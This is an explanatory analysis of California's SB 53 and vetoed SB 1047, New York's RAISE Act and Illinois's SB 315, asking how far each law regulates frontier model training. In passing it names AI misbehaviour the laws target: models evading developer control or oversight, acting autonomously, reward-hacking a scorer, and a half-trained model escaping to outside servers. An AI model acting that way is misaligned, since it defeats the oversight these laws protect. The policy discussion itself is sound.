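# State frontier AI safety laws and whether they regulate how models are trained

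## Training a frontier model, and the ways a law can touch it

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted safety laws for the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three address rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human supervising it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, considered SB 53 unusual because it puts requirements on model developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rather than on businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

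The three laws use training to define what they cover. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "frontier developer" is, roughly, whoever carried out or started that training. It is less clear whether the laws also regulate training, and people who describe such laws professionally describe them differently.

Descriptions of the three state laws differ in whether they emphasize development, deployment or disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), counts SB 53 and the RAISE Act among "proposals to regulate AI model development". Digital Policy Alert, a technology policy database, files the Illinois law under "ML and AI development" in *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). National Law Review's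 *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the focus of New York's law as the "development and operation" of frontier models. But the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) presents all three as laws about "safe deployment", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) presented SB 53 as a set of disclosure and reporting obligations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI (American Enterprise Institute), uses the phrase "mandated transparency".

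These are labels more than arguments, and some of them are compatible. CSIS also calls the state requirements light-touch, so its description of them as regulating development does not necessarily mean that a state official can interfere with a training run. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act*, had a section headed "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use". The current text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026), shortens the heading to "Transparency requirements". A heading imposes no duty, so little follows from the change, but it shows how loosely the word "training" can be applied to a law. The choice of words still matters because some federal proposals would block state laws on AI "development" in particular. GovTech's *Proposed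 Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would do this.

### From pre-training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights. Training means adjusting those weights.

In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the weights start as more or less random numbers. The developer feeds in a broad body of text, and often code and images, in small fragments. At each step the network predicts the next fragment, a program measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of fragments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. To do this, it has to learn grammar, facts and programming, and also a fair amount of chemistry and biology,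 which is the source of much of the worry about weapons. The developer has to make the main choices before the run begins: the data, the size of the network and the amount of computing power. Changing one of these afterwards can mean starting again, at great expense.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material. The method can be much the same as in pre-training, but the data might be a few thousand examples of good answers, or legal documents, or polite refusals of dangerous requests. It usually costs far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, even if they didn't build the model.

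In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, and a person, a second model, or an automatic check (such as whether a computer program runs) scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the model can become better at a task than any example the developer could have given it. But the process also strengthens behaviour that merely looks good to the scorer.

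Testing measures a model and normally leaves its weights unchanged. Developers test saved snapshots during training as well as the finished model, and they sometimes let outsiders test them too. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before public release. These agreements are voluntary. Before pre-training starts, there is no model to test, only forecasts based on smaller or older models, so a law that required evidence of safety at that point would have to accept forecasts.

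Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. The model may write software, run experiments, generate training data for the next model or score that model's attempts. Release means making the model available to outsiders. SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) uses the word "deploy" for this and defines it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving someone a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same exception and extends it to research. Under that wording, sending a snapshot to the federal testers would not be a deployment, but letting a few chosen customers use the model for their own work probably would be.

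Companies now train, use and release models in overlapping stages. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training a model in January. In February its engineers start using a snapshot to write code, while reinforcement learning continues on the same model. Testers find a problem in April, and the developer fine-tunes the model to fix it. Selected customers get access in May. In August the company releases an improved version, built on the same pre-training with three more months of reinforcement learning. By then the first version is producing practice problems for a successor. If a law asks when training ended, no single date is a good answer. A duty that falls due "before release" of the August version comes after most of the training that shaped that version, but in the middle of the company's training work as a whole. A duty that applies "during training" covers months when much of the staff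 already relies on the model.

SB 53's drafters seem to have known that training continues after a model exists, and often after it is on sale. The Act's computing power threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Elsewhere the Act treats a "substantially modified version" of an existing model much like a new one.

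The drafters did not specify where training ends and other activities begin. SB 53 and the Illinois Act both define catastrophic risk by reference to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but neither defines development. The term must include training and presumably also includes design and testing, so a law can cover development without addressing training specifically.

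### Five ways a law can touch training

It is therefore more useful to ask what each clause of a law would make a developer do differently, before or during a training run, than to ask whether the whole law "regulates training." There are five kinds of answer. The italicized clause under each is an invented example, not taken from any of the three laws.

1. Training decides who is covered. *"This Act applies to any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power."* The developer owes nothing in respect of the training itself. It becomes subject to whatever duties come next, and those may all concern something else. A company near the line might choose a smaller run to stay out of the law, but the clause does not require it to.

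2. A duty must be met before or during training. *"A developer shall file a safety plan with the State before it begins to train a covered model."* Here the State has a hold on the run, because starting without the plan is a violation. Once the plan is in, though, the clause leaves the developer free to train as it likes.

3. A rule governs how training is done. *"A developer shall not train a covered model on laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses."* This one concerns data. A ban on some training method or a cap on a model's size would be the same sort of rule, and so would a requirement of permission. CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI openly argued for the licensing of powerful models. If a company needed such a licence before it could start a run, and the government could refuse it or attach conditions, the licence would belong here and not with the filing of a plan.

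4. Facts about training must be disclosed. *"A developer shall publish a summary of the data on which it trained the model."* The developer can comply by writing a document after the run is over. It may still train differently, since a company that has to name its sources might drop the embarrassing ones, but the pressure then comes from readers, customers and plaintiffs.

5. A duty at another stage, or a company promise made enforceable, changes training indirectly. *"A developer shall comply with the safety policy that it has published."* The word "training" appears nowhere in this clause. If the company's policy includes a promise to halt a run when a test goes badly, however, breaking that promise is now a violation of state law. The company wrote the rule, and unless some other clause prevents it, the company can rewrite it. A ban on releasing any model that fails a safety test would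 work on training by another route, by giving the developer a strong reason to train the model to pass.

Some clauses fit more than one description. For example, a requirement to test a model every month during training and publish the results would both impose a duty during the run and force disclosure about it.

Duties that apply all the time are harder to classify. A developer has to pay its staff while a model is training, but that doesn't make wage law a regulation of training. A duty should therefore count as applying before or during training only if the clause itself ties it to training, for example by making it a condition of starting or continuing a run, or by applying it to an unfinished model. A duty to guard the weights of unreleased models is a borderline case. It would bind the developer during training, from the first saved snapshot, but complying with it changes who can access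 the weights without affecting how the developer sets them.

How much of this counts as "regulating" training is partly a matter of taste. A strict definition includes only duties tied to a training run and rules about how to carry it out, while a looser one adds compulsory disclosure. If every indirect effect counts, almost any safety law regulates manufacturing, because companies design products to meet safety rules, as car makers do for crash tests. Indirect effects may turn out to be the larger part of what a law does, but showing them takes a different kind of evidence. We can mostly tell whether a clause sets coverage, timing, method or disclosure by reading it. To tell whether it changes training indirectly, we also need to know what companies have promised and what they then do.

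### When the three laws apply, and who enforces them

| Law | Signed | In force | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security for disclosure statements |

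New York has two signing dates because its governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes. The first date, 19 December, comes from the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which was issued that day; KPMG gives 16 December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version the following March, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which relies on a summary by the law firm Wiley. The Illinois date is from Digital Policy Alert (2026).

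States enforce these laws mainly through lawsuits. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53's chapter on frontier developers. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, lets New York's Attorney General sue for penalties and rules out private suits under the Act, and the Illinois Act does likewise. In New York and Illinois, a state agency can also impose its own penalties when a large developer's disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the company and its owners, is missing or false. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in saying that only the attorneys general can enforce the laws.

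New York has been preparing for its law to take effect. Its financial regulator opened an online portal for developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law, according to the National Law Review. At the end of that month, California's was still the only one of the three laws in force. For New York and Illinois, only the text of the law is available, with no record yet of how anyone has applied it.

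## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill with duties before training

A year before SB 53 became law, the California Legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to meet certain duties before they began training a model. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). The Assembly approved the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill is still a useful example of how a state law could tie duties to the start of a training run.

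Wiener amended the bill substantially, and some of the commentary describes earlier drafts. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), targeted "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

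### Which models the bill covered

Until 2027, the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training, so it could tell from its own plans whether the duties applied. According to the technology law blog Inside Global Tech, the computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and the cost threshold was meant to exclude small companies. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

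The bill set a lower threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. The bill's definition of "developer" treated fine-tuning on this scale as "initial training", so the duties before training applied before a large fine-tuning run as well as before pre-training.

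Under SB 1047, the original developer was meant to remain responsible for smaller fine-tuning runs of its model. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the bill this way and puts the dividing line at $10 million. But the bill's text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning is one of the easier ways to remove a model's safeguards.

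### Before the training run

Suppose a company was planning a run that would cost $150 million. Before it began to "initially train" the model, it had to:

- set up reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-resourced and sophisticated attackers;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control;
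- adopt a written safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General;
- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

The largest item was the protocol, which had to describe protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to "avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and say when the developer would order a full shutdown. An outsider had to be able to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. The bill's definition also required the protocol to make compliance with its own terms a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it.

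The list also includes a few continuing duties, such as a yearly review of the protocol. A developer can't complete future reviews before training starts, so the list makes more sense as a set of arrangements that had to be in place at the start and continue from then on. Once it had made these arrangements and sent the Attorney General the redacted protocol, the developer could have begun training without anyone's approval.

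An earlier draft would have required developers to list, before training, the specific tests they planned to run, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The August amendments instead required a detailed record of tests before deployment, because testing is iterative and developers might not be able to specify the tests in advance. The final bill still required a testing procedure before training, but that procedure could be fairly general.

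### Before use or release

The bill imposed more duties once a model existed. Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the developer. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both the release and the use.

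In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the prohibition then covered only commercial or public use, which left companies unsure about models they used in-house. The final text settled most of this by covering uses other than training or evaluating the model. It would have covered an engineer's use of a half-trained model to write the company's software. It probably would also have covered a company's use of one model to generate training data for its successor, because the exception was for training "the covered model" itself.

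Because of the exception, this clause also would not have stopped a developer from continuing to train a model it already knew to be dangerous. Only the developer's own protocol or the general duty of reasonable care might have required it to stop.

### Audits, penalties and computing clusters

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, including with the duties before training, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of the model's first release or first use outside training and testing. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting autonomously, without being asked, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical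 harm. The bill did not limit these reports to released models.

The duties before training were weaker in practice than they appear when listed. For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for the $150 million run. But these penalties were available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that started training without any protocol and harmed nobody would probably have owed nothing. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, although Calvin noted that California courts grant one only when the conduct threatens irreparable injury.

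Under the bill, a judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

The bill also put duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. These duties covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. A first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000, and fines for related violations were capped at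 $10 million.

### Which clauses acted on training

The table sorts the main clauses by the five ways a law can touch training: coverage, timing, method, disclosure and indirect effect.

| Clause | When it applied | How it touched training |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and cost thresholds | Before training | Coverage |
| Cybersecurity protections | Before training | Timing, as a borderline case |
| Capability for full shutdown | Before training | Timing |
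| Safety and security protocol | Before training | Timing; also indirect, because the company had to follow any training rules it wrote |
| Publication of the protocol | Before training | Timing and disclosure |
| Other measures, with reasonable care | Before training | Timing, with a possible effect on method |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | Before use or release | Indirect |
| Prohibition at unreasonable risk | At use or release | Indirect |
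| Audits and compliance statements | Yearly | Disclosure |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Disclosure, if the incident occurred in training |
| Checks on cluster customers | When a customer used enough computing power | Indirect, through the supplier |

No clause in SB 1047 directly regulated the method of training. The bill did not ban any training data or technique, cap the size of a model or require a licence. The shutdown clause required only that developers be able to stop a training run, and left them to decide and document when they would do so.

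The duty of reasonable care comes closest to regulating how models are trained, because a developer "produces" a model by training it. If a company had trained a model on detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, and someone had later used the model to make such a virus, the Attorney General could have argued that a careful developer would have filtered the data. But a court would have considered that argument after the harm, in light of what comparable companies did, and the company would have had no rule about data to consult beforehand.

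State guidance might have made the duty more specific. The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance every year on preventing unreasonable risks, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. That guidance could have covered training methods, but developers would only have had to "consider" it.

After the veto, thezvi wrote that the required safeguards and policies mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." That fairly describes the duties before training, but it understates the prohibition on risky use and release, which applied regardless of the company's policy.

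### The objections, and what the sponsors changed

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision. He described the bill's core as a safety evaluation before release and the ability to shut a model down, so his emphasis was on testing a finished model.

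One objection was that the fixed computing threshold measured the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a spring 2024 draft meant to address this also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped the performance test and relied on the agency to update the number of operations. This gave developers a threshold they could check before training, but it left out smaller models of equal ability. The agency also could not lower the fixed $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that and fall outside the law, even if the resulting model was just as dangerous.

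Critics also worried about the bill's effect on researchers and open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI startup founder, argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported. The sponsors responded with the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* described it as an exception for researchers who spend less than that on an open model. Calvin added that people who fine-tuned an open model would have to count only their own computing power, since they might not know how much fine-tuning others had already done. The shutdown duty also covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have to recall weights that others had already downloaded.

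Critics complained that a developer might be liable for what other people did to its model. Calvin answered that the developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. It would not be liable, he said, if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model made no difference. The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

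These changes reduced the problem but did not remove it. A company that wanted to publish its weights would still have had to consider what others might do with them, and could not have published if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause a critical harm. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model and add safeguards later, which is much harder once the weights are public. The bill therefore burdened open models mostly through its duties at release, while its duties before training were the same for open and closed developers.

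### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", while smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

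He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was partly right, because the duties applied to a model however it was used, but they were meant to prevent only extreme harms.

In his veto message, Newsom was open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He wanted it to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Fortune reported that he called for a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings, but the message does not include that limit.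 It also contains no objection to duties before training as such, and no discussion of whether a safety protocol should come before or after a training run.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message was inconsistent because it faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The two criticisms do imply opposite changes, since covering small but dangerous models would have widened the bill and exempting low-risk uses would have narrowed it. A law based on measured risk could in principle do both, but only once the risk had been measured.

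### What the working group recommended

Newsom gave that problem to a group of experts. He asked Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version that June.

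Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not argue for or against any particular bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models and outsiders could check those claims. They wanted more openness about where training data comes from, how companies manage safety and security, what tests they run before deployment, and what effects their models have afterwards. They also favoured a system for reporting harmful events and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models.

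Under the five-way test, most of this is disclosure, including the openness about training data. The group advised developers and governments to think about risk early, because early design choices are hard to undo, but it did not propose requiring developers to have a safety plan before starting a training run.

The group's discussion of thresholds helps explain why duties before training are difficult to write. It advised against relying on training compute alone and suggested using it, if at all, as an easy first filter. It was more hopeful about thresholds based on tests of risk or on a model's actual impact, which is close to what Newsom had asked for. But it noted that a developer can estimate computing power before training, while test results come only after development and impact can be measured only after deployment. A developer can hardly follow rules about training data if it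 learns that they apply only after the model is on sale. A law that selects models by measured risk therefore has trouble imposing duties before the first training run. The computing threshold, despite its faults, made SB 1047's earliest duties workable.

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener followed with SB 53, which keeps a computing threshold but mainly imposes duties to publish and report. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, presented the bill as enacting the working group's recommendations.

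## California's SB 53: what it requires and at what stage

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on developers in two parts of California law. Sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code cover what developers must publish and report, and a new chapter of the Labor Code, starting at section 1107, protects employees who warn about dangers.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The rest also apply to smaller frontier developers, such as a startup that has raised enough money for a very large training run but has little revenue.

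| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | No later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The same |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
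| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | At all times |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times |
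| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | At all times |

None of these duties is a condition of starting a training run or of continuing one.

### Catastrophic risk and internal use

The Act's main duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a risk, both material and foreseeable, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm, which must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

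- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Ten unrelated cyberattacks that each cost $200 million would probably fall outside it too, because no single incident reaches $1 billion.

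The Act refers several times to "internal use" but does not define it. An engineer who writes the company's software with an unreleased model is clearly using it internally, but it is less clear whether training counts. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which suggests that training a model is not in itself a use of it. On that reading, a model that writes practice programs during its own reinforcement learning is under development, while a model that scores another model's attempts is in internal use. Developers have to decide for themselves what counts as internal use, and their decision affects which risks they report to the state. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions and also left internal use undefined.

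### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that applies to its frontier models. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
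4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
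9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, says that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage the risks from their models' capabilities. For example, a company might set a capability threshold at the point where a model could guide a biology student through work that normally requires an expert, and promise to release a model above that threshold only with a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Another company could choose a different threshold and safeguard.

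SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, but the company could write that it rarely uses any. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore overstates the duty when it says that frameworks must show alignment with standards and include independent assessments. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) more accurately says that the law leaves the standards and methods to the company, then requires the company to follow what it has written.

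The company can change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule weeks after the company adopts it, possibly during a training run.

The Act does not say that the framework must exist before training starts, but a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past the computing threshold. If a large retailer started its first such run on 1 March without a framework, from that day it would be in breach of the duty to publish one, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The run itself would still be lawful, whereas under SB 1047 starting it without a safety protocol would have been the violation.

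### Transparency reports

When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took to follow its framework. Companies can put all of this in a system card, the document many already publish about a new model's abilities and tests.

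A developer can comply without reporting its training data, the amount of computing power it used or its training methods. (A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to document their training data.) The item on "other steps" could require some information about training, but only if the developer's framework covers training. If a developer committed in its framework to removing virology protocols from the training data, for example, its report would have to summarize what it did to meet that commitment.

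Developers can redact information to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Internal-use summaries and incident reports

Transparency reports cover only models that a company has made available to outsiders. For models used internally, large frontier developers send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. The committee considered this reporting important because the most serious risks may appear well before deployment.

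SB 53 requires a company to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. This requirement does not itself oblige the company to carry out assessments or set a date for them. The obligation to assess comes from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses these risks.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must limit access to staff who need the information. Business groups still objected that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries, and thought reporting every three months was unnecessary.

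All frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering them. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use, so the duty extends beyond released models. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the requirement as immediate notice to OES.

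Members of the public can report incidents too. OES has to review the developers' reports and may review the public's. The business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, though the Act allows it to file an amended report later. OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least substantially equivalent.

### False statements and penalties

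No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban covers statements about unreleased models as well as products, so a company that knew its monitoring had failed during a training run could not lawfully announce that the monitoring was working.

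The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that complies with the Act;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers. A startup that failed to report a critical safety incident would break the law but owe no penalty under this section, although the Attorney General might be able to act under a more general statute.

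The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a company that ignored its framework throughout a three-month training run had committed one violation or many. The penalties are much smaller than under SB 1047, but they do not depend on actual harm or an imminent threat. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to fix mistakes before facing a penalty, but the Legislature did not add such a period.

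### Employees who report dangers

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain concerns, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

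To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a breach of the law, so an employee on the safety team who thought a planned training run was catastrophically dangerous could report it before the run began. For these protections, catastrophic risk also includes risks from a frontier developer's general-purpose models that fall below the computing threshold.

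Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can award attorney's fees and block the retaliation while the case continues. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) contrasts this with the Act's other duties, which private citizens cannot enforce in court.

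California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside the covered group when they report legal violations. It would protect a software engineer who reported a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect one who reported a dangerous training run that broke no law.

### The wording closest to training

SB 53's most direct reference to training is the word "development" in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a framework should deal with risks that arise while a company is still training a model. If a half-trained model got onto outside servers during reinforcement learning, and the company's framework considered only what customers might do with the finished product, there would be a good argument that the framework was incomplete. But the definition does not tell the company what to do about the risk.

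The framework must also explain how the developer applies mitigations, some of which happen in training. A company worried about biological weapons could filter its data before pre-training, fine-tune the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave training unchanged and screen customers' questions. The Act does not specify which to use. But if the company includes a training measure in its framework, it must carry out that measure.

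The Act ties the review of risks and mitigations to decisions to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". It does not define "extensively". Using thousands of copies of a model to write code for its successor would probably qualify, while a week of testing by a small team probably would not. Many companies start using a model internally while they are still training it, so a review could take place during training. However, the company would need the review only to use the model more widely, and could continue training without it. The Act also does not prohibit deployment when the review goes badly, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited it if an unreasonable risk remained.

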